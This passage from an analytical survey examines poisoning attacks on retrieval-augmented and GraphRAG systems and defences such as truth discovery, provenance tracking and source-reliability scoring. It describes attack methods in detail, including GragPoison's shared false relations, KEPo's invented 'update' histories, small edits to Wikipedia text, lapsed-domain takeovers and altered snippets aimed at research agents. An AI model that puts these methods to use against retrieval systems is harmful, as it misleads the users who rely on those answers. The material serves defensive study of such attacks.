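The entries in that row may be wrong even if every page is right. Suppose a program misreads "worked with BEA" as a statement about employment. If ten pages use that phrase about Carey, the program will record from all ten that Carey works at BEA. Copy detection would then treat the pages as ten sources sharing a false value, although none of their authors made the error.

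Google's Knowledge Vault project, introduced in 2014, ran 16 extraction programs over the web to collect triples. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that errors by such programs are far more common than errors on the pages. An earlier method treated every combination of page and program as a separate source, so it could not tell the two kinds of error apart.

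Their example concerns Barack Obama's nationality. Four of eight web pages give it as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting extractions gives a tie.

Knowledge-Based Trust breaks the tie by estimating what each page states before it estimates what is true. Each program has two rates: R, the chance that it extracts a triple the page states, and Q, the chance that it extracts one the page doesn't state. If a program extracts a triple, the method adds log(R/Q) to the evidence that the page states it. If the program doesn't extract the triple, the method adds log((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative.

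| Program | R | Q | Vote if it extracts the triple | Vote if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | .99 | .01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| E2 | .50 | .01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| E3 | .99 | .06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| E4 | .33 | .22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| E5 | .17 | .17 | 0 | 0 |

Four programs extract "USA" from the first page, for a total of 11.7, so the page almost certainly says this. Only E4 extracts "USA" from the sixth page, for a total of −9.4, so the method treats the extraction as an error. It also treats most of the stray mentions of Kenya as errors.

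That leaves four pages for USA and two for Kenya, and the method applies ACCU to these pages. With a reliability of .6 for every page and ten possible false values, each page contributes a ratio of 15. USA gets 15⁴, or 50,625, and Kenya gets 15², or 225, so the probability of USA is .995. The full method estimates the programs' rates along with the pages' reliabilities.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples and estimated the reliability of 119 million pages. They wanted a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, since many gossip sites attract plenty of links without being accurate.

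### What the two-layer model leaves open

Separating the two kinds of error protects honest pages from blame for a program's mistakes, but it does little against planted pages. In the Obama example, three more pages that clearly state "Kenya" would put Kenya ahead five to four and raise its probability to about 94%. The method also ignores copying between pages, because nobody had managed to run copy detection on billions of sources.

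It may even favour an adversary slightly, because an adversary can state a falsehood in a sentence that every extraction program can parse, while honest authors don't write for these programs. If the sixth page really had said "USA", but in wording that only E4 could parse, the total would still have been −9.4 and the method would have discarded a true claim.

Many pages also contain too few facts to be judged on their own. Knowledge Vault extracted only one triple from each of more than a billion pages. To handle this, Knowledge-Based Trust pools small pages with others from the same website until it has enough triples to estimate their reliability. This is sensible for a bookshop's catalogue, but on a site that anyone can edit, it gives a planted page the same reliability estimate as the accurate pages it is pooled with.

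GraphRAG normally uses a single language model to extract everything, so the two-layer model can't compare extractors, which it needs to do to work. With E3 alone, every triple it extracted would have a .94 probability of being on the page, including the claim about Kenya that E3 wrongly extracted from the seventh page. With all five programs, the probability for that claim was .07. An operator could run several extraction models, but judging by the panel of nine language models described earlier, they would probably share many mistakes.

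### Books with two authors

ACCU and Knowledge-Based Trust both assume that each item has one true value. Dong and colleagues note that this is wrong for relations such as "child", but say it works well enough in practice. The assumption can also fail for book authorship, because a book can have more than one author.

Suppose Ahmed and Brown wrote a book together, and four shops list its authors. Shop A lists Ahmed and Brown, B and C list only Ahmed, and D lists Ahmed and Clark. If each name is treated as a competing value, the four votes for Ahmed count against Brown. With a reliability of .8 for every shop and five possible false values, ACCU gives Brown a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Treating each list as a value doesn't help, because "Ahmed" alone then gets two votes and the correct list gets one. A rule that accepts any name with enough votes can't separate Brown from Clark, since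 each has one vote.

Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) proposed the Latent Truth Model in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*. The model estimates separately whether each name is correct, and it treats omissions as evidence. A shop makes a negative claim about Brown only if it lists the book but leaves Brown out.

Each source has two rates. Sensitivity is the probability that it lists a true value, and specificity is the probability that it leaves out a false one. A shop that gives only first authors has low sensitivity and high specificity, so its omissions mean little but the names it does list are credible. To find the odds that a name is correct, the model multiplies the prior odds by one factor per shop:

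if the shop lists the name: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

if it omits the name: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Here are plausible rates for the four shops.

| Shop | Lists | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor if listed | Factor if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ahmed, Brown | .9 | .99 | 90 | .10 |
| B | Ahmed | .5 | .99 | 50 | .51 |
| C | Ahmed | .5 | .99 | 50 | .51 |
| D | Ahmed, Clark | .7 | .80 | 3.5 | .38 |

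With even prior odds, Brown's odds are 90 × .51 × .51 × .38, or about 8.6, which is a probability of .90. Clark's odds are .10 × .51 × .51 × 3.5, or about .09, which is a probability of .08. Ahmed has a probability close to 1. The model therefore returns the two correct authors, Ahmed and Brown, even though Brown and Clark have one vote each.

In practice, the model has to estimate the rates. It first labels every name true or false at random, then revisits each label and redraws it using the rates implied by all the others. After many rounds, it averages the later labels. On a set of film directors, 50 rounds were enough. Zhao and colleagues also had to assume in advance that specificity is high, about 99%. Otherwise the model could swap true and false throughout, as other methods can on items with two values.

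They tested the model on a cleaned version of the AbeBooks data from the earlier bookshop study, treating each author's name as a separate claim. It judged 99.5% of the names correctly, compared with 88.0% for majority voting. TruthFinder also scored 88.0%, because it accepted every name. On the film directors, a set chosen to be difficult, the model scored 89.2% and voting 82.1%. Voting did about as well as the model on the books when a name needed only a fifth of the votes, but nobody could have known in advance to choose that threshold.

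When a fact can have several true values, an adversary can add a falsehood without displacing the truth. Suppose an adversary plants a shop that has the same rates as B and lists Ahmed and Clark. This multiplies Clark's odds by 50, which raises Clark's probability from .08 to .82. Brown's probability falls only to .81, so the model now reports three authors. The main evidence against Clark is shop A's omission, but an obscure book may have no shop with complete lists.

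Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. When malicious sources add many false values, honest sources gain specificity by leaving them out, which makes the honest sources' own errors harder to detect. They suggest running the model repeatedly and removing the sources with the worst estimated rates after each run. This should catch sources that lie often but not a source that lies about only one book.

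An agent also has to decide which relations can have several values. People can hold two jobs, so allowing only one value for "employer" could make the agent reject a true second employer, while allowing several would let it accept a false one alongside the true one.

### Why ordinary poisoning works less well on graphs

Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, the attack described at the start, on ordinary RAG and on GraphRAG, using four sets of about 300 questions that require combining facts. They then tried GragPoison, a new attack designed for graphs. The table gives the share of targeted questions that the system answered wrongly.

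| Question set | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

PoisonedRAG did worse on graphs partly because the language model that extracts facts to build the graph may leave out the false claim, or favor the better-supported account if both appear in the same chunk. The claim also tends to end up on a poorly connected entity, which ranks low in retrieval. These obstacles help, but the attack still worked on more than half of the questions.

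### One false relation, many questions

GragPoison targets a relation that several questions depend on. In the paper's example, one user asks how to detect the computer worm Stuxnet and another asks how to stop it. Both answers depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, so one false triple about the technique can make both wrong. In the main tests with GPT-4o as the attacker's model, each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The attacker could not see the graph and had to infer the shared relations from the questions.

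The attack also plants further relations that connect to the false one. GraphRAG ranks well-connected entities higher, much as a voting method favours a value with many supporters, but it doesn't check whether the connections come from independent sources. Increasing the number of supporting relations from zero to three raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60%. This breaks premise 2, because one author's statements count as separate support. A method that counted sources instead of connections would be harder to attack this way, unless the adversary also used several identities.

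The attack did not change the system's answers to a sample of other questions, so an operator who monitored only general accuracy would not have noticed it.

Liang and colleagues tried several simple defences, with little success. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Perplexity was hardly better than chance at identifying planted text written by GPT-4o.

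### Small edits to trusted pages

An attacker may not need to add documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who can only change some words in text the system already trusts, such as a Wikipedia article.

Their targeted attack rewrites the few passages that most affect the part of the graph used to answer a question. In tests, it succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% of those about the 2008 financial crisis and 91.2% of those about Japan's asset price bubble, with Wikipedia's articles as the source for the last two. PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 70%. Premise 1 fails under this attack, because agreement on a page's other facts is no evidence that a newly changed sentence is true.

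The abstract highlights the 93.1% figure, and the introduction pairs it with an edit of 48 words out of 94,496 in *The Little Prince*. But that was the smallest edit to the book, and the average was 155 words. For the Wikipedia articles, the average was over 300 words, or about 0.8% of the text. The totals may also be wrong, because *The Little Prince* has roughly 17,000 words in English, and 94,496 looks more like a count of characters. If so, the edited shares were about five times as large as reported.

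The other attack makes small changes to pronouns and names so that the system no longer recognises two mentions as the same person or thing. It adds no false claim that truth discovery could reject. Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, which they count at 134,072 words. After the change, only 56% of the graph's entities and 28% of its relations matched the original. They report that accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG, a simpler system of the same type. Replacing words with synonyms, without targeting references, lowered accuracy only to 85% on both.

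This attack breaks premise 5 directly and could also weaken truth discovery in a larger collection. Suppose two sources as reliable as S1 both say that Carey works at UCI, but the graph files one of the claims under "the professor". That leaves one honest source supporting the claim about Carey instead of two, which nearly halves the number of false identities an adversary needs.

The results come from small tests. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, so a fall from 95% to 50% could mean nine extra errors on 20 questions. They also report no comparison with a second graph built from the unedited text, although a language model might well extract somewhat different entities from the same text on a second run. Each graph came from a single document, so no other source could contradict the edits. The study is good evidence that graph construction is fragile, but it doesn't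 show how well the attacks would work when several independent sources describe the same facts.

The defences tested were filters that look for suspicious text, and their F-measures were only .04 to .13, where 1 is perfect. Comparing a page with its earlier versions seems more promising, at least for sites such as Wikipedia that publish their edit history.

### False updates

Facts change, so an agent that ignores new information will soon be out of date. An adversary can exploit this by presenting a falsehood as the latest development. The true value then looks outdated, and honest pages that state it no longer contradict the false claim.

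*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack on this idea. The attacker can ask the system questions and add text to public sources that it may collect, but can't see its graph. KEPo has a language model invent a sequence of events that leads from the system's current answer to the false one. It also invents earlier background, so that the true fact sits in the middle of a coherent story. When there are several targets, it links the invented stories so that they support one another.

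The attack uses the true fact to connect the false one to the graph. In the researchers' tests, the success rate of ordinary poisoning fell by up to 80% when they moved from conventional RAG to GraphRAG. They attribute the drop to planted facts that conflict with the graph or end up in small, isolated clusters. An invented history avoids both problems, and Chen and colleagues report that it succeeds more often than earlier attacks.

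They also give a mathematical argument based on conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

perplexity = p(Y | X)^(−1/length of Y)

A contradiction of a known fact is plausibly less surprising when the text explains what changed. But part of the calculated drop in perplexity comes from the longer text. Perplexity averages over the words, so if a false statement has a perplexity of 100, a passage twice as long with the same total probability has a perplexity of 10. The calculation therefore exaggerates how much more believable the explained version is.

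GragPoison's results support the main idea more directly because the attack also presents its false relations as changes. When Liang and colleagues removed the claim that the change was recent, the attack's average success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points from 88.5%. Removing the explanation for the change lowered the rate by 11.6 points, and removing the explicit denial of the old fact lowered it by 7.0. The claimed dates fell after the model's training ended, so the model could not check them against its training data. False updates can also mislead newer models that read documents directly, as the DenialRAG study found with GPT-5.5.

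Truth discovery can handle outdated claims by dating items, so that claims about different times concern different items. A false update exploits this. If someone plants a page stating that Carey left UCI last month, S1's older claim concerns a different item. The new item then has only one source, and nothing contradicts it, however reliable S1 is. Premise 5 fails here because the method can't determine whether the two claims compete.

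A genuine change looks much the same on the day it happens. An operator could require an independent source to confirm a change before the agent accepts it, but the agent would then learn of real changes more slowly. Favouring the older value has the same drawback, as KNDB's failures on changing facts showed.

### Scoring the triples

Some defences try to select trustworthy triples before the model answers. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) does this using the model's uncertainty. It extracts triples from the retrieved text and finds short paths through them that are relevant to the question. It then measures the entropy of the model's answer, once without any retrieved text and once with each path. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. The system keeps only the paths that raise the entropy by more than a set amount, which is 1 bit for two of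 the three models tested.

The reasoning is that a path that makes the model less certain probably corrects an outdated memory. Suppose the model is certain of its answer, so the entropy is 0. A path that makes four answers equally likely raises the entropy to 2 bits, so the system keeps it. A path that confirms the model's answer doesn't raise the entropy, so the system drops it. If the model's memory is right and the first path is planted, the filter keeps the planted path and drops the one that supports the correct answer.

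Liu and colleagues tested conflicts between retrieved text and the model's memory, but not poisoning attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, their method raised average accuracy across four question sets from 68.6% under ordinary RAG to 78.8%. One of these sets, FaithEval, tests whether a model follows its context even when the context contradicts known facts. A high score on FaithEval therefore shows that the system defers to retrieved text, which is desirable if the text is an update but dangerous if an attacker planted it.

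Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score the triples themselves. A language model considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is right, then gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system combines this with relevance:

score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It then builds chains of high-scoring triples, one step at a time, and answers from the chains. The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of three sets and added one false document per question. In one version, the scores came from the language model. In the other, the researchers supplied them, with 10 for genuine documents and 1 for false ones. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with Llama 3 8B, when the system answers from the triples alone:

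| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| TruthfulRAG | 38.1 | 28.0 | 16.9 |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring step | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG with the model's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG with supplied scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

Even without credibility scores, ReliableRAG achieved most of its improvement over ordinary RAG. Adding the model's own scores gained about two points on two of the datasets and nothing on the third. TruthfulRAG did about as well as ReliableRAG without scores, even though its filter seems to favour planted claims. Extracting triples and assembling the relevant ones therefore appears to have helped more than judging their credibility. The large gains came when the researchers told the system which documents were false,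 which an agent would not know.

The model's scores separated the two kinds of triple poorly. A triple from a genuine document outscored one from a false document about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This somewhat understates the model's ability, because false documents also contain true statements. But the scores come from the model's memory, so they can't help much with an obscure person, an invented product or a change that happened last week. Neither defence estimates how reliable the sources are.

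Jiang and colleagues did not test an adversary who knew about the scoring. The same language model, GLM-4-Flash, wrote the false documents and judged the triples. An adaptive attacker could choose claims that the model can't check, such as a false update.

Liang and colleagues came closer to using source reliability against an attack designed for graphs. They added a line to each passage in the MuSiQue corpus that rated clean text 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness and questionable text 3 out of 5. This cut GragPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger reduction than from any of their other defences. The attack still worked almost half the time, even though the researchers who assigned the ratings knew which text was clean. One likely reason is that the model only read the rating as text, whereas a truth-discovery method would use it to calculate each claim's weight. To do that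 in a graph, the system has to record which source each triple came from.

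## Provenance: tracing claims to where they came from

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which sources it passed through. Recording the page a triple came from gives only part of this, because that page may have taken the claim from somewhere else. The record begins with the evidence root, the original observation, measurement or document from which the later reports derive.

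### Ten articles and one press release

Suppose a company announces in a press release that its new phone runs for 40 hours on one charge, and ten news sites rewrite the release. An agent that looks up the battery life finds ten articles by different authors on different domains, with little wording in common. All ten have the same evidence root, the company's own test, if it ran one. An eleventh site that buys the phone and times the battery adds a second root, and its result is worth more to the agent than ten more rewrites.

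Provenance helps an agent decide how many times to count a claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. If ten sites repeat a battery-life claim from a company's press release, the sites may have good reputations because their earlier stories were accurate. A digital signature could prove that the company issued the release, and every article may link to it. The battery may still last only 25 hours, less than the release claims.

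Copy detection would help little here because it relies on errors that sources share across many items, and these sites share a single claim that nobody has checked yet.

### What reports alone cannot show

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks what a system can infer about origins if it sees only the reports themselves. He calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the answer to what the earlier reports already provide. With Θ for the true answer, R for the earlier reports and Z for the new one, the condition is

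I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is mutual information, here the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. The definition ignores authorship and motive, so an honest rewrite of a press release can meet it as easily as a planted page.

Bara's main theorem concerns a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. There are two reports, each correct with the same probability p, which lies between one half and one. The system knows p and sees that both reports answer "yes", but it sees nothing else. Either the second report is an exact copy of the first, or the two are independent given the true answer. The correct probability of "yes" is then

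- p, if the second report is a copy
- p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), if the reports are independent.

For p = .7, these are 70% and 84.5%. The system has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output and will be wrong in at least one. Its larger error is at least half the gap, or 7.2 percentage points. Choosing the output at random doesn't improve the average.

For two reports, the unavoidable error is at most about 7.5 points by the formula, but it grows with the number of reports. If ten reports agree, the right probability is 70% when nine are copies and 99.98% when all ten are independent, so any single output is off by at least about 15 points in one of the two cases.

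The theorem applies only partly to the web, because an agent can see more there than the theorem's conditions allow. A web page has a date, an author, links and often a named source, and honest journalists usually write "according to the company" when they rely on a press release. The theorem also covers only a single question. If two sources had both answered 20 questions, copies would agree on all 20, while independent sources with p = .7 would do so about one time in 50,000. So the theorem doesn't rule out detecting copying between sources that have answered many of the same questions.

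Planted pages come much closer to the theorem's conditions. Whoever plants them chooses the byline, the links, the named source and whatever else the pages state, so the agent can't treat these details as evidence of separate origins. The agent doesn't know p for such pages either, and Bara notes that withholding p only makes the problem harder.

### Weighing reports by their origin

It would also be a mistake to count every group of reports with a shared root as exactly one report. Ten people who read the same long document may each misread a different part, and comparing their accounts removes some of those errors. Bara models this for numerical claims. The root differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each report adds a reading error of its own with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m reports has an error variance of

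σ² + ν²/m

More reports shrink only the second term, so ten thousand perfect summaries of a wrong document are still wrong. In this model, the earlier formula for the effective number of sources is exact, with r = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Bara's provenance-aware method weights each root's group of reports by the inverse of that variance, then combines the groups. The values he measured give an r of .33, so 16 reports from one root count as about 2.7 independent reports, while 16 reports from 16 roots count as 16.

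To test the method, he had a small language model read short invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. No memo stated the total, so the model had to work it out from three other figures. Each memo was also somewhat wrong about the true revenue. The table shows how often a method's 95% interval contained the true revenue across 300 invented companies.

| Reports | Separate memos | Treating reports as independent | Provenance-aware |
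|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% | about 94% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% | at least 85.0% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The method that ignored origins became badly overconfident as the number of reports from one memo grew. When every report had its own memo, the two methods performed the same, so the overconfidence came from the shared origin rather than the number of reports.

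The provenance-aware method still fell short of 95% coverage because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. Its reading errors had a correlation of .72, so 32 readings of one memo carried only about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. A version that allowed for this correlation covered the true figure 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test that version after seeing the first results, but he estimated the correlation from separate data. An agent that has several copies of one model read the same page should therefore expect the extra readings to add little.

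These results measure how much it helps to know each report's origin. Bara gave the method the identity of each report's source memo, which an agent would have to find out for itself.

### Same wording, different origins

A second experiment tested whether a system could find the reports' origins by comparing their text. For each of 200 invented companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four memos. A program then replaced the explanation in each report with prepared text, worded either alike or differently across the reports, and left the estimate unchanged. A deduplication method grouped reports with similar explanations and treated each group as one source.

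Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four shifted it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method merged 62% of the pairs from different memos with similar wording, and it separated 85% of the pairs from the same memo with different wording. At every similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

This result is less surprising than it sounds because the program wrote the explanations without looking at the reports, so the text contained no trace of the memo for any method to find. Real rewrites usually keep some of the original's figures and quotations. Bara calls the design a deliberately artificial stress test, and its results are weak evidence of how often deduplication fails on ordinary news.

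Still, it fairly represents an adversary who can vary both the wording and the supporting details. It also shows a risk to honest sources. Two weather stations that publish separate measurements in the same standard format could look like one source and lose half their combined weight.

### Do search agents cite separate roots?

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own check of the final answer. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several pages that traced back to a single original source. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the share may differ elsewhere, but it is high for answers that look well supported.

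The researchers then built a benchmark, CSEG-Bench, to test whether a language model can spot this and related faults. A judge goes through up to six steps:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources trace to at least two evidence roots?
4. Do the retrieved pages conflict, and did the answer notice?
5. Did the answer sum up the agreement accurately, or attribute each side of the conflict to its source?
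6. If there was a conflict, did it weigh the sources sensibly by authority and date?

The label is the number of the first step the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every step that applies.

Real answers rarely reach the later steps, so the researchers constructed test cases. They took real questions with their retrieved pages, grouped the supporting pages by evidence root, and added invented pages where a case needed something like a second root or a contradiction. They rewrote each answer to fail at a chosen step or pass them all. Three frontier models checked the cases and human experts made the final selection, which left 1,160 of the 1,856 cases. In 184 of these, several citations share one root.

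The instructions for step 3 list the signs that sources share a root: near-identical text, the same specific numbers or quotations, attribution to the same agency or company statement, and publication through different channels of one organisation. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as separate roots, even if they concern the same event. An article that only reports what "multiple outlets" have written is grouped with whatever it summarises.

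| Judge | Correct labels | Average length of a judgement, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.3% | 3,725 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 59.6% | 1,238 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 76.0% | 6,939 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 83.9% | 2,105 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum effort | 86.6% | 13,437 |

The trained Qwen3-4B had an average F-measure of .89 on step 3 alone, so a small model can learn the task well enough to run on every answer. Longer reasoning did not always improve judgement, and GPT-OSS-120B dropped to 50.1% at high reasoning effort.

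Zhao and colleagues also used the trained judge as a reward model, using its scores to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of retrieved pages. An independent judge's average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, but much of this gain came from the model learning to cite at all. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with two or more roots rose only from 57% to 65%. The model couldn't search for new pages, so it couldn't add a second root when every supporting page had the same one.

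None of these tests included an adversary. The signals all come from the pages' own text, and an attacker can invent different numbers, quotations and interviews for each planted page. A poisoner would invent pages just as the researchers could when a benchmark case needed a second root, and the correct label treated those invented pages as independent support.

A rule based on date format, lack of web clutter and short text found 90.5% of the researchers' first invented pages, with no false alarms. After the researchers matched each invented page to the others in its set, the rule found none.

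### Trust from outside the vote

Since text can be faked, an agent needs some evidence outside the control of whoever wrote it. Each kind of evidence depends on someone's judgement about whom to trust, and an adversary can try to gain that trust instead of forging the text.

| Evidence | Who supplies the trust | How an adversary could acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability scores by type of source | The operator, and whoever labels the documents | Get a false page labelled as research or news |
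| Shared reliability records | Users who rate the answers | Submit false ratings, or earn honest ones first |
| Signed content | Whoever confirms that a key belongs to a name | Steal the key, or mislead its owner into signing |
| Links from trusted sites | The authors of those sites | Buy links, or take over a site that already has them |
| Questions with known answers | The operator who holds the answers | Answer those questions correctly |

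The simplest approach is to give each type of source a fixed score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by such a score: .95 for peer-reviewed research, .90 for government, .75 for established news, .50 for blogs, .40 for user posts, .35 for unknown sources and .30 for text written by AI. A blog post with a similarity of .9 scores .45, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of .6, which scores .54.

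The researchers tested this on 120 health documents, ten of them planted, with ten questions and five retrieved documents per question. The planted documents filled 16 of the 50 places without the scores and 14 with them, and for two questions, more planted documents were retrieved with the scores than without. This is a poor result, given that every planted document was accurately labelled as AI-written or user-generated. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained a better label would escape the penalty. A false blog post relabelled as peer-reviewed would score .86 instead of .45.

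The labels a page gives itself are the weakest. Chen and colleagues found that even when an agent did not endorse the false claim, fake signs of trustworthiness moved its answer part of the way towards the attacker's, most often on financial questions. Their agents were also more vulnerable when pages of different types appeared to agree.

A shared record lets a system score sources on their past performance instead of the operator's opinion. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) store each source's score on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can quietly change it. After each answer, the user reports whether it was right, or the system compares it with a known answer. Sources gain points if their documents contributed to a right answer and lose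 points if they contributed to a wrong one. Each source also signs a summary of the question and the current scores, so anyone can trace an update to a real query.

The signature shows that the source took part in the query, but not that the user's rating was honest. The blockchain would preserve a false rating just as it would a true one, and at the prices the researchers used, recording an update cost about one to three US cents. Unless something limits who can submit ratings, an adversary with many user accounts could cheaply build up a source's record. This is the problem of false identities again, this time among raters.

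The scores worked well in a simulation with six sources, in which the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of the correct words with random ones. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.7%, close to the 44.2% reached with clean sources. When each source held only some of the documents, the gain shrank to about two points, because the most reliable source often had nothing relevant. As in RA-RAG's test, the errors were random rather than planned by an adversary.

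A publisher can sign content with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. This would help against impersonation, such as the video that falsely carried the name of *Le Point*, if readers expect the magazine's videos to be signed and notice when one isn't. A signature doesn't verify the claims in the content, so a signed press release can still overstate a product's battery life.

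Bara suggests that cryptography might also let a journalist prove that two stories rest on separate informants without naming either, but he leaves the method to future work. It would have the same limit, because two recorded informants may be the same person or may not exist. Someone would still have to control how evidence roots are created.

A link from a trusted site is a little like vouching for a page, and search engines use such links to help rank results. But people link to pages for many reasons, and a high rank can lead an agent to trust a page too much, as happened with the false article at the top of the results in *The Synthetic Web*.

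Questions with known answers are the hardest of these to corrupt, because the operator holds the answers and the source can't influence them. But an adversary can still pass by being accurate about everything except the target, as with the reputations in KNDB.

### Expired domains and edited pages

An adversary can take over a source with a good record instead of waiting to build one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply this could be done with image collections used to train AI models. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it once it lapses. For about $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million.

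The researchers bought several lapsed domains from each of ten collections, served no images from them, and logged about 15 million requests a month. They found no sign that anyone had poisoned the collections by buying such domains, but criminals had already bought domains that once belonged to banks or supplied code to other websites.

If a truth-discovery system attaches reliability to a domain name, a new owner would inherit the old owner's record. Under ACCU, the buyer of a site with a reliability of .98 could outweigh S1 on Carey's employer from the first day. An operator can reduce this risk by resetting a site's record when the domain changes owners. Carlini and colleagues used a similar check to search for past attacks, looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. Checking for a new owner wouldn't catch a break-in, because the owner stays the same.

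Their other attack concerned Wikipedia, and it produced the estimate that PoisonedRAG cites. Training datasets use periodic copies of Wikipedia, so a false edit made shortly before the copying stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected blocks and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

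The figure therefore has little bearing on an agent that reads the live site, where a false edit matters only while it is up. Of the edits that editors reversed, about half lasted five minutes or less and 90% lasted a day or less. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy for a day or so before releasing it, and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. An agent could likewise ignore any edit until it has stood for a day, though it would then miss the latest news. Neither approach catches a false edit that no editor notices.

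Since 2023, six of the image collections have published hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, so downloaders can reject altered files. Three later collections did not. Hashes suit fixed collections but not the live web, where an agent that rejected every changed page would have little left to read. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing.

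The larger change is that agents now read editable pages while answering. Zhang and colleagues found that research agents keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. They simulated adding about 13 words to the search snippet of one such page. Three open-source agents received the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs. The agents named the attacker's invented product or business in 38% to 51% of those runs, or 22% to 37% of all runs. Moderators of Reddit forums about supplements have since reported real attempts to do this. In a simulation based on 460 questions about supplements, one altered page led an agent to mention a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

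Products differ widely in how exposed they are. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in those of OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers also blocked eight user-content sites for one of the open-source agents, which stops the attack on those sites and lowered the reports' average quality rating only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the rating reflects how well a report is written more than the knowledge in its sources. For a question such as how to cancel a subscription, what customers have written may be the only evidence that doesn't come from the company.

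### What new sources lose

Every form of outside trust favours sources that are already trusted. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scores, a document from an unknown source that matches the question perfectly can't outrank a peer-reviewed one whose similarity to the question is above .37. Their system can adjust the scores after each question, but only for the types of source that reach the top five. In the test, the score for government sources rose from .90 to .995 over ten questions, while the score for unknown sources stayed at .35.

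The blockchain records showed the same tendency, with the best source's share of the documents used rising from about 40% in the first hundred questions to more than 80% later on. That was the right outcome in a simulation where the sources never changed. On the web, it would give a better new source little chance to prove useful, and an adversary would need to take over only one source. Lu and colleagues reduce this concentration by choosing sources at random in proportion to their past usefulness, so a low-scoring source still gets some questions.

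Giving new sources little weight, like limiting identities, mainly affects obscure items, since established sources cover most everyday questions. Raising the weight of all new sources would help adversaries as much as honest sources, because the agent can't tell them apart by their records.

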